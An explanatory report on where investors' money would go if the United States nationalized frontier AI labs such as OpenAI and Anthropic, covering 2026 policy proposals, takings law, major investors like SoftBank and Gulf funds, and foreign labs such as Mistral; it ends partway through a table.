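# Where private AI capital would go if the United States nationalized its frontier labs

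## Nationalization and the question it raises for investors

A frontier lab trains AI models that are among the most capable available. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Outside investors have funded the growth of both. Nationalization transfers ownership of a private company to the state, with or without compensation. In 2026, several American politicians, including the president, suggested that the government should own part of these companies, and a few writers wanted it to own all of them.

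The US government had not nationalized any lab by December 2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay on events up to June of that year, judges that the government was not close to doing so and predicts that officials will tighten their control step by step while leaving the labs in private hands. Investors still have reason to think about a takeover, because they put money in years before they get any back. If they moved their money elsewhere, it might fund the same kind of AI under another government or not fund AI at all.

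### How investment becomes computing power

Frontier compute means the advanced chips and data centers that labs use to train and run the most capable models. A lab needs a great deal of it before a new model earns anything. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2026), explains why sales may not cover the cost. A model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models perform about equally well, which keeps prices down, and competitors a few months behind give similar models away.

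Schneier and Sanders want public ownership, so they have a reason to portray the business as hopeless. But a lab can need outside money even when every model it makes is profitable. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $2 billion after running costs. The model is profitable, but if the next one costs $5 billion to train, the lab is still $3 billion short.

The lab sells new shares to fill the gap. It spends some of the cash on salaries and much of the rest on computing, which it often rents from a cloud company under a multiyear contract. The cloud company can use that contract to borrow money for land, power and chips. Lenders therefore add to the money investors provide, and if the lab lost its backers, somebody else could be left with a half-built data center. These data centers are large industrial sites. One definition in a 2026 Senate bill starts at 20 megawatts,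 enough for about a thousand server racks at 20 kilowatts each.

Strategic investors want something besides financial return, such as chip sales, cloud customers or access to technology. Some also sell to the labs, so a chipmaker that funds a lab may get part of its money back as orders. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala or the Qatar Investment Authority. The stock market is the newest source of capital. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to go public in June 2026, and Anthropic's shares have traded since November.

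### From reporting duties to full takeover

A shareholder owns a claim on a fraction of a company's future profits, usually with voting rights. The state can reduce the profits, the fraction or the voting rights, and it can do much of this without owning any of the company. In soft nationalization, the state uses licences, access rules, procurement or minority stakes to gain increasing control over a company that stays privately owned.

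| State action | Effect on a shareholder's claim on profits |
|---|---|
| Reporting duties | The claim stays whole; the lab bears some compliance costs |
| Control over releases | The claim stays whole, but officials can delay or shrink the profits |
| Minority stake | No loss if the state pays a fair price for its shares; a loss in proportion to the stake if it pays nothing |
| Majority ownership | A smaller claim, in a company that need no longer put profit first |
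| Full takeover, private rivals allowed | The claim ends in exchange for whatever compensation the state pays; investors can back another US lab |
| Full takeover, private rivals banned | The claim ends on the same terms, and investors have no US frontier lab left to back |

The US has some experience with the mildest forms. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement, with no licence required, in which labs give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. The Cairo Review reports that AI executives nonetheless believe officials now expect early access. Also in June 2026, the government temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

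Delay costs shareholders more in this industry than in most. If a model has six months to earn back its cost before something better replaces it, a one-month delay can use up a sixth of that time. Customers may also decide not to depend on a product that officials can withdraw. The Cairo Review article argues that some would turn to Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

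According to that account, officials might go further if a model showed alarming cyber or biological abilities, regulators learned of a training run too late, the military came to depend on the labs, or China made a breakthrough. Even then, a direct takeover would raise compensation and constitutional questions that nobody could settle quickly.

Investors can price expropriation risk before they know whether a takeover will happen. This risk is the chance, as they see it, that a state will take an asset or most of its value. Suppose they see a 5 percent chance each year that the government takes a lab and pays half its value. They expect to lose about 2.5 percent of their holding a year, so they will want roughly that much extra return to invest. If they expected full compensation, the extra return would be close to zero. The terms of a takeover therefore matter as much as its likelihood,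 and a government that only talks about confiscation can make a lab's next funding round more expensive.

The ban on rivals may matter even more for where the money goes. If the government took one lab and left the others alone, investors could back its American competitors. A ban would prevent that, as would a law against the technology itself, which Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has proposed. His office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a prohibition on artificial superintelligence with a "corporate death penalty" for companies that try to get around it, which would end shareholders' claims without giving the state a company.

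### The American proposals of 2026

The word "nationalization" entered the congressional debate in September 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models and develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included an evaluation program of the same name in a much larger discussion draft, which uses the same phrase.

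The nationalization study is easy to miss in the draft, which runs to nearly 300 pages, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). The summary in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, describes the testing program without mentioning nationalization. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects to the study, and objects at greater length to a rule that labs must hand over code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters) on request before they may deploy a model. The rule is probably more serious for investors, because the weights are much of what they paid for, while the study would take nothing from them.

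On June 5, President Trump told reporters that the government might take equity stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said of the American people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He was still pursuing the idea later that month (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). The administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, so the suggestion was less outlandish than it would have been a few years earlier.

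In OpenAI's version, each leading AI company would give 5 percent of its equity to a public fund. Moon (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent, describes the shares as a donation, and reports that OpenAI had discussed it with White House officials for over a year. If OpenAI issued new shares to provide a 5 percent stake, an investor with 10 percent of the company would end up with 9.5 percent. A backer might readily accept that to avoid political conflict.

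Senator Sanders proposed a stake ten times as large. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, whose text he released on June 18, would require each large AI company to issue new shares to the Treasury, for no payment, until the Treasury held 50 percent. Our investor's 10 percent stake would fall to 5 percent. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. These directors could pursue worker welfare, public safety or environmental goals even at the expense of the other owners, who could not sue them for it. Private investors would still own half the company, but the board would be free to forgo the profits they had a claim on.

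Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but after the first payment, the company would owe the Treasury an equal number of shares whenever it issued more, whether to new investors or to its own staff.

For a company that has to keep raising money, this second provision could hurt more than the first. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion, half of it already owned by the government, wants to raise another $10 billion. It must give the Treasury one share for each share it sells. New investors will insist on $10 billion of stock for their $10 billion, so the share price has to fall by a tenth. The old shares are then worth $90 billion, and the new investors and the Treasury each receive shares worth $10 billion. The old private shareholders, who own half of the old shares, lose $5 billion. As the amount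 raised approached the lab's value before the sale, the share price would approach zero.

Investors could not avoid the tax by moving their money elsewhere in the AI supply chain. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centers, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics or large AI models. That includes chipmakers and cloud companies. The senator's estimate depends on including them, because it puts half of the companies' total value at $7 trillion, which implies a total of $14 trillion. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split those off.

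The Center Square quoted some analysts opposed to public ownership who predicted that the Sanders bill would drive AI companies offshore. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a government with shares in AI companies cannot also regulate, buy from and prosecute them neutrally. Leddy reported in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that DeHaven also pointed out that no federal sovereign wealth fund exists and that a president cannot create one by executive order. Of these objections, only the offshoring prediction bears on where the money would go, and it needs evidence because a company that wants to leave must still find chips, power and staff elsewhere.

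In August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued for full public ownership if stock market investors decide that OpenAI and Anthropic are not worth owning. The government would then run research like the national laboratories and computing like a water or power utility. They rule out a "golden parachute" for investors, and they do not ask for a ban on private labs. Anthropic's stock market debut suggests that their condition is some way from being met. If it ever were, the takeover itself might displace little money, because investors would already have lost or withdrawn most of it. A government that seized a lab at the height of its value would displace far more. Spencer Ackerman seems to have something like that in mind. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October, he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and does not want oligarchs to hold it.

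### What investors could do with the money

Investors cannot move most of the money they have already put into a lab, because the lab has spent it. The chips and buildings stay where they are, whoever owns the lab. Investors can redirect any compensation the government pays and the money they would have put into later funding rounds. These two amounts can be very different, since a takeover without compensation gives the old shareholders no cash but still leaves next year's investors looking for something to buy.

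Some of those investors would stay in AI and could back a foreign lab, an open-weight developer, or an application company, which builds products on AI models without training frontier models itself. A dollar invested in a foreign frontier lab buys much the same things as a dollar invested in OpenAI did, while an application company may spend it on salespeople.

Other investors would leave AI for government bonds, real estate or whatever else offered a better return for the risk. A pension fund that bought shares in a lab because it expected high returns has no commitment to the technology, and it might not invest in another AI company if it concluded that any successful one was liable to seizure. Economists who study competition between products use the diversion ratio, which here is the share of displaced money that goes to a given alternative. These shares, including the share that leaves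 AI, sum to one, and a later calculation uses them.

Still other investors would be unable to move their money. A former shareholder might spend years in court over compensation, or a government might forbid an investment in a foreign rival. Even if the money reached a foreign lab, export controls, which require government permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals, might block the hardware. A lab with billions of new dollars would have trouble spending them on frontier compute if it lacked permission to import advanced chips. The Sanders bill contains a narrower barrier, a set of tax rules under which many AI companies that moved their legal home abroad would still count as American. Those rules would not stop the companies' investors from funding a different lab.

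A takeover could increase the world's frontier compute, reduce it, or move it abroad. Little would change on the first day, since the same machines would be running under a new owner. After that, much would depend on whether Congress paid for the data centers that private investors no longer wanted to fund. If it paid for all of them, and displaced money also built new ones abroad, the world would have more frontier compute than before. If Congress paid for few and most investors left AI, the world would have less than private owners would have built. If foreign labs received most of the money and could get the chips, compute would mainly move abroad. Some mixture seems most likely, in which American construction slows, foreign construction speeds up by a smaller amount, and the world ends up with less frontier compute than it otherwise would have, with a larger share of it outside the United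 States.

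## Who funds the US labs and what they could reinvest

The companies that sell chips and computing power to the labs are also among their largest investors. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from three companies. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), Amazon committed $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia, which both have computing to sell to OpenAI, committed almost three-quarters of the total. Where the money would go after a takeover depends largely on companies like these, which would have reasons to stay in AI that a pension fund lacks.

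### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Anthropic has a similar set of owners. Before its stock market debut in November, the company projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of it afterwards and Google 13.7 percent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (The Irish Times, *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO*, 2026), so the two stakes would be worth about $220 billion and $205 billion. These are probably overestimates, because headline valuations often include shares promised to staff and ownership percentages often leave them out. The exhibits to the filing indicate that Amazon caps its stake at 12 percent (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026), which is less than the projection, but a difference in counting might also explain that gap.

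Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering. Anthropic (2026) named them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. They paid $83 a share, the same price as the public, for shares that generally carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The suppliers evidently wanted orders and a rising share price rather than control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) lists chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD among those that Anthropic uses.

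If the US government took over Anthropic, Nvidia would lose an investment but keep a customer, because a government lab would also need chips. Nvidia would then have little commercial reason to fund a replacement abroad unless the government ordered fewer chips than the private owners had planned to. It might hold some of its money as cash, since a lab funded by the Treasury would not need help paying for chips.

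The cloud companies have more to lose. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, which bill the customer, take a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." If the government kept the best models for itself, these companies would need other models to sell. Google trains its own and would probably spend more on them. Under a ban on private rivals, though, Google would lose on both its own frontier work and its Anthropic shares.

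Some suppliers have lent money as well as buying shares. Rijo describes $42 billion of Broadcom notes that fund Anthropic's chip rentals, with 9 percent interest that compounds instead of being paid in cash as it accrues. Lenders usually do better than shareholders in a takeover because the buyer normally takes on the company's debts.

Microsoft has the largest stake in OpenAI of any supplier. It held about 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, according to *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. OpenAI has issued many shares since, and if Microsoft bought none of them, the round that began in February would have cut its stake to about 23 percent.

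### State funds from the Gulf and Singapore

Gulf governments want a domestic AI industry as well as a return on their investments. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, Fortune, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates wants AI to contribute 40 percent of its economy by 2031, and Saudi Arabia wants 12 percent by the end of the decade. Both are spending heavily on data centers, and a stake in a lab can strengthen a government's ties to a company that might rent them.

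The most exposed Gulf investor is MGX, which Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 launched in 2024. It owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), and its chairman is the Emirates' national security adviser. Anthropic at first refused money from the region on national security and moral grounds, but later changed its mind. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi wanted a dedicated AI investment vehicle and set MGX a target of more than $100 billion in assets. If MGX lost its shares in the American labs, it would almost certainly look for other AI investments, including the projects Abu Dhabi already backs at home.

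HUMAIN, a Saudi company with money from the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, is in a similar position. It invested $3 billion in xAI in February, shortly before xAI merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Its stake then became SpaceX shares. HUMAIN is itself an AI business, so it would probably put compensation into its own operations. The Qatar Investment Authority has backed Anthropic and xAI, but it is a general sovereign wealth fund and could just as easily invest the money outside AI, in hotels for example.

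Singapore's two state investors are closer to the Qatari case. GIC, a leading investor in Anthropic's February round, manages the country's reserves and tries to earn a long-run return above inflation. Temasek owns a broad portfolio of companies. Neither has to hold a stake in a frontier lab, and both could move into chip companies or out of technology without breaking any promise to their government. They would presumably consider how likely another takeover was and how much compensation they would receive.

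### SoftBank

SoftBank is tied more closely to a single lab than any other outside investor. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) reports an agreement to bring its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion, for about 13 percent of the company. SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, linked the purchase to its "ASI strategy" (for artificial superintelligence). On an August call with investors (SoftBank Group, *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call*, 2026), its finance chief described the goal as becoming the leading AI platform provider. The plan includes data centers and chips from Arm, the chip designer that SoftBank controls.

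OpenAI is also SoftBank's tenant. *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026) describes an eight-gigawatt complex in Ohio that a SoftBank-backed company expects to own and run, with OpenAI leasing it for 20 years. A takeover could lower the value of SoftBank's OpenAI shares but make the lease more secure, since the US government is a safer tenant than a startup. If officials decided that they did not need the complex, SoftBank could lose on both. Either way, SoftBank would want to stay in AI, but it might not be able to afford to, because it paid for much of its OpenAI stake with borrowed money.

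### Investors who mainly want a return

Venture capital firms that backed the labs early usually couldn't put compensation straight into the next AI company. Pension funds, universities and rich families commit money to a venture fund for a fixed period, often ten years, and the fund generally pays out the proceeds when it sells a stake. The firm would then have to persuade these investors to commit money again. Its partners know the industry well and would probably still want to back AI companies, with application companies an obvious choice, but the investors might prefer something safer.

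Public shareholders paid $93.5 billion for Anthropic's stock in its November offering, more than any venture firm could supply. Anthropic received 98 percent of the money, and earlier shareholders who sold stock in the offering received the rest. Once the shares began trading, the money buyers paid went to other investors rather than to Anthropic.

The same distinction applies to compensation. A former Anthropic shareholder who buys Nvidia stock on the exchange is still invested in AI, but the cash goes to the seller, who may spend it on a house. The money funds a data center only if the seller invests it in one, or if higher share prices encourage companies to issue new stock. Index funds would make similar purchases automatically. They hold every company in an index in proportion to its size, so they would spread the proceeds across all the remaining companies, from chipmakers to supermarkets.

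The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is a large owner that fits none of these groups. It held equity and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. Full compensation would make it a very rich charity, but it seems unlikely to use the money to start a rival lab in another country.

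### How much of the money comes from abroad

The foreign share matters because a Japanese or Emirati investor has fewer ties to the United States. Nobody publishes a complete list of how much each investor put in, so any estimate must combine a few known amounts with guesses about the rest.

OpenAI's round grew after the February announcement. The round valued the company at $730 billion before the new money, and Hancock gives the latest private valuation as $852 billion. The difference suggests that OpenAI raised $122 billion in total, including $12 billion from investors outside the original three.

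| Funding round, 2026 | Total | Foreign money with a known amount | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $122 billion | $30 billion from SoftBank | 25 to 34 percent |
| xAI | $20 billion | $3 billion from HUMAIN | at least 15 percent |
| Anthropic, May | $65 billion | none; MGX invested an undisclosed sum | unknown |

Foreigners supplied at least $33 billion of the $207 billion, or about a sixth. If they also supplied the other $12 billion at OpenAI, another $5 billion at xAI and 30 percent of Anthropic's round, their share would be about a third. A quarter is a reasonable guess, but it could be anywhere in that range. The foreign share of the November stock offering is even harder to judge, because Anthropic did not say where the public buyers came from. TSMC was the only foreign company among the seven suppliers.

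An investor's nationality also doesn't reliably show whose money is at risk. The table counts SoftBank as Japanese, but JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs were among the lenders that financed its investment in OpenAI. American venture funds often invest money for foreign clients.

### Money in the lab and money still in hand

According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand in October. The November sales added $117.6 billion before fees, so the company may have ended the month with close to $250 billion. Its shareholders could not invest that cash elsewhere after a nationalization, because it belongs to the company and would pass to the state. If the government paid $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, it would get about a sixth of that back in the company's cash.

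Money that investors have not yet handed over is much easier to redirect. Google can tie $30 billion of further funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. If the government closed Anthropic to outside customers, the lab would probably miss those targets, and Google could keep whatever it had not yet paid. Other planned investments have no contract behind them, so investors could cancel them quickly.

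The amounts the labs raised in 2026 seem a better guide to the size of this second pool than their spending commitments. OpenAI's round and Anthropic's share sales in May and November come to about $305 billion. Even this may overstate a normal year, because a company goes public only once, although OpenAI has not yet gone public. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which leaves about $550 billion after the cash on hand. Customers would pay for much of that and lenders for some of the rest, so $550 billion is far too high an estimate of new share sales.

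Even if the government took over the labs without compensation, investors might have roughly $300 billion a year to invest, minus whatever they needed to cover their losses.

### What the Constitution requires

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation." Courts usually measure this by fair market value, the cash price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking. They consider what the owner lost, regardless of what the property is worth to the government. Anthropic's shares trade every day, so courts would naturally start with the market price. For OpenAI, judges would have to choose between valuations that differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Its last private round valued it at $852 billion, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives its latest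 target as $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier figure.

Government talk can lower a lab's price before the government buys it. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, officials threaten to seize it, and its shares fall by half. If compensation were based on the price on the day of the takeover, the threat would save the government $500 billion. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), a case about land for a federal water project, the Supreme Court excluded from compensation a rise in value that the project had caused. Courts have applied the same idea to falls in value. Shareholders would try to use it, but they would have to prove how much of the fall came from the threat and how much from other causes, such as a better Chinese model.

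The government can take the property first and leave the owners to sue for payment, provided that the law gives them a reliable way to get paid. It then owes interest for the delay. Foreign owners can claim too. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court applied the same protection to a Russian company whose ship contracts the government had seized. It is less clear whether a fund owned by a foreign state would be protected.

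If the government took control of the labs without buying them, their owners would find that much harder to challenge in court. When a rule lowers the value of property but leaves it with its owner, courts generally apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action, and owners usually lose. A lab's backers would have trouble claiming that regulation surprised them, because the labs had been asking for some of it. Senator Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent stake calls the transfer a tax, and courts have rarely treated taxes as takings.

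### One lab under four sets of terms

In this example, a lab is worth $1,500 billion, the value the offering put on Anthropic. We assume that its shareholders owe $100 billion that they would have to repay if the shares disappeared, and that outside investors have set aside $120 billion, about what Anthropic received in November, for the next sale of stock. The table shows how much the investors could put into something else, in billions of dollars, ignoring taxes and legal fees.

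| Terms | Proceeds from the stake | Loans repaid | Money not yet invested | Left to reinvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full value in cash | 1,500 | 100 | 120 | 1,520 |
| Full value in bonds, which owners sell at a 10 percent discount | 1,350 | 100 | 120 | 1,370 |
| Half of market value in cash | 750 | 100 | 120 | 770 |
| Control without purchase; shares fall 40 percent | 0 | 40 | 120 | 80 |

Paying investors in full and in cash might do more to create foreign competitors than a harsh takeover would. Anthropic had raised at most about $260 billion from investors in total by the end of November, and a payment of $1,500 billion would be nearly six times that. Most of the lab's value exists only as a share price, which nobody can spend on chips, and the government would be turning it into cash. If a fifth of the payment went to foreign labs, they would receive $300 billion, more than Anthropic's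 investors ever gave it.

Not all the recipients would want to reinvest. Amazon and Google would collect more than a quarter of the money between them, and much of the rest would go to founders, staff and early backers, who might prefer to keep their money safe. The government would also have to raise the money, and if it borrowed, lenders would supply $1,500 billion that could have gone elsewhere. AI could still end up with more money, because the cash would move from buyers of government bonds to people who had chosen to invest in AI.

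If the government paid in bonds, the owners would have to sell them to raise cash for reinvestment. When Congress reorganized bankrupt railroads in the 1970s, it paid for their lines in securities, and the Supreme Court upheld the plan in 1974 partly because the owners could sue for cash if the securities were worth too little. The 10 percent discount in the table assumes that the owners can sell freely. If the law made them hold the bonds for ten years, they would have a safe asset but almost nothing to reinvest during that time, although some could borrow against the bonds.

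Owners could receive only half of market value, even though that might seem unconstitutional, if a court set a low valuation or if they settled to avoid years of litigation. That payment would still release $770 billion, several times what a lab raises in a year. But the investors would have lost $750 billion, and they would consider that loss before choosing another lab.

Soft nationalization, in which the government takes control of the labs without buying them, frees the least money for reinvestment. Shareholders can sell only to other investors, so as a group they get no cash out. In the table, lenders demand $40 billion back because the shares they relied on when lending have fallen by 40 percent. Investors have to repay this from money set aside for new investments, which leaves $80 billion. Soft nationalization could therefore leave less American money available to foreign labs than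 a full purchase would, even though it looks milder than a seizure.

### What SoftBank would have left

SoftBank is an example of how debt changes what a single investor could reinvest. It valued its OpenAI shares at $99.6 billion at the end of September, according to Singh. It then completed a final purchase of $10 billion, which brought its stake to about $110 billion.

Three SoftBank loans financed its OpenAI stake or depend on it. The largest is a $40 billion facility due in March 2027, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) shows that it drew $10 billion from this facility in July. In August it borrowed another $10 billion on terms that depend on the value of its OpenAI shares. A third loan, of $11.9 billion from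 around 20 banks, followed in September, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). If SoftBank drew all three in full and none of them replaced another, it would owe about $62 billion on them.

Accounts of the August loan disagree on whether SoftBank pledged its OpenAI shares as collateral. Hoffman (2026), in *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets*, describes the stake as collateral and adds that SoftBank had bought part of it with a loan from many of the same lenders. Singh, who examined the terms more closely, reports that SoftBank did not formally pledge the shares. The collateral is a cash account, and SoftBank has to add cash or repay the loan if the shares lose much of their value. The lenders could not seize the shares under this agreement, but a government takeover on poor terms would still cost SoftBank cash just when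 it wanted to buy something else.

With full compensation, SoftBank could repay $62 billion in loans and keep $48 billion. At half of market value, it would receive $55 billion, which would not cover the loans. It would need about 56% of market value before its stake yielded anything to reinvest. The $40 billion facility has no collateral, so its lenders would have no special claim on the compensation, but SoftBank would still owe them the money.

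SoftBank could survive even without compensation, because it owns a great deal besides OpenAI. In August it put its net asset value, meaning its holdings minus its debt, at 58.3 trillion yen, or roughly $365 billion. It tries to keep net debt below 25 percent of the value of its holdings, and below 35 percent even in an emergency. The ratio was 13 percent in June. If SoftBank borrowed the last $10 billion for OpenAI as planned, losing the whole stake would raise the ratio to about 23 percent, based on the August figures. If its other holdings then fell by 30 percent, the ratio would reach about 33 percent, and SoftBank would sell assets or at least put off new investments.

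SoftBank's method of counting also produces a lower ratio than that of S&P, the credit-rating agency. S&P includes loans backed by shares in the companies SoftBank invests in, and it estimated that the ratio was already 33 percent in March, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings*. SoftBank lost about $7 billion in the quarter that ended in September, according to *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026). A company in this position may be unable to fund a new frontier lab even if it very much wants to.

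### Whether fear would drive investors out of AI

All of this assumes that investors with money would consider another AI company, but they might not, because a government that had taken one lab could take another. The most likely target would be whichever company had become most valuable or most capable. Expropriation risk would rise even for firms the government had never mentioned.

Even a small rise in the return investors want can cut a company's value a lot when its profits are far away. Suppose investors expect a startup to be worth $100 billion in ten years and want a return of 15 percent a year. They would pay about $25 billion for it today. If fear of a government takeover makes them want 17.5 percent, they would pay about $20 billion, a fifth less, even if the startup's technology and customers stayed the same.

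Nationalization would affect venture funds more than most investors, because they make their money on a few big successes and only successful companies are at risk of being taken. A fund that puts $1 billion into each of 20 companies might get half its money back from nineteen of them and $50 billion from the other, for a total of $59.5 billion. If the government takes the winner for half its value, the fund gets $34.5 billion, which is still a good result. If the government pays only what the fund originally invested, the fund gets $10.5 billion and has lost almost half its money.

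The fear would also depend on the price the government paid. An investor might see a purchase at $1,500 billion as a good exit, but a seizure at half that price might scare the same investor away from any company resembling a frontier lab.

Markets in 2026 give some evidence, though none from an actual takeover. When Anthropic sold shares in November, President Trump's and Senator Sanders's proposals had been public for five months. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and bought all the extra shares on offer. They apparently thought confiscation was unlikely. But the resulting valuation was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and it is impossible to tell how much of the gap, if any, came from politics.

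Bad news spreads from one AI company to others. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13 percent in one day in September, when calls for a slowdown in AI development pulled down the whole sector (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). They fell by as much as 16.58 percent on November 20, in a broad decline of technology stocks (EconoTimes, 2026, *SoftBank Shares Tumble*). A seizure is much more severe than a slowdown, so it could presumably cause a larger fall. Still, banks had agreed to the $11.87 billion loan for OpenAI only the week before the September fall, and they had offered SoftBank more than the $10 billion it originally sought.

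Investors with a mandate or a business in AI are the best test of the claim that everyone would leave AI. MGX exists to invest in it, HUMAIN builds it, SoftBank has organized itself around it, and Nvidia could not leave it without changing its core business. These investors are also a large part of the market. SoftBank and the suppliers provided $136 billion, or about 59 percent, of the $229.5 billion in OpenAI's February announcement and Anthropic's November sales. The other 41 percent came from the public offering, whose buyers could easily sell their shares.

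So the claim is too strong for the first group, but it may describe the second fairly well. Even the committed investors do not have to fund frontier labs. Amazon can build data centers for other customers, MGX can buy power plants for them, and Google can spend the money on its own models if the law allows. If they did back another lab, they would probably demand better terms, or prefer one in a country whose government they trusted or controlled.

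They would also struggle to replace the investors who left. MGX hopes to manage a little over $100 billion, which it would build up over years and spread across many companies. Public investors paid nearly that much for Anthropic's shares in a single offering.

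## Foreign labs and state-backed AI projects abroad

Displaced money would create foreign competitors only if foreign developers could use it. Mistral, a French lab, raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) in September 2026. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, no European technology company had ever completed a larger equity round. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in May, almost nineteen times as much. After a takeover, investors might have about $300 billion a year to redirect. If they sent a tenth of it to foreign labs, those labs would have to spend the equivalent of more than eight Mistral rounds every year.

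### Mistral's open-weight business

Researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. Its models are open-weight, so a bank or a ministry can run one on its own machines, where no foreign government can switch it off. Because Mistral gives away these weights, it charges instead for custom training, software, help with running the models and, increasingly, computing power.

Mistral's data centers need a lot of capital. The Next Web's *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* describes a large data center near Paris and a €1.2 billion project in Sweden. *What is the recent moves by Mistral to raise finance?*, a short digest of press reports, gives a target of 200 megawatts by 2027 and mentions $830 million of bank debt to help fund it. Microsoft agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European infrastructure, so an American company will pay for some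 of the capacity that Europeans might consider their own.

American investors already own part of Mistral. PSG Equity, a Boston firm, co-led Mistral's September funding round with Samsung Electronics and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Nvidia and funds that BlackRock manages also took part. Lightspeed has backed Anthropic too. If these firms lost their stakes in American labs, they could buy more of Mistral.

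Investors who moved their money to Mistral would pay a high price relative to its revenue. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that the company expected to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, so investors valued it at about 24 times that figure. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, and its offer price valued it at about 18 times that. Investors paid more per dollar of revenue for Mistral even though its models are weaker. The Next Web judges that Mistral trails OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese labs with both businesses and consumers. Investors may expect Mistral to grow faster from a small base, or they may be paying for its distance from the US government.

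### Cohere, the Gulf, Japan and South Korea

The other candidates include labs that need money and governments that have plenty of money but no leading lab.

| Developer or country | Money | Computing | Position |
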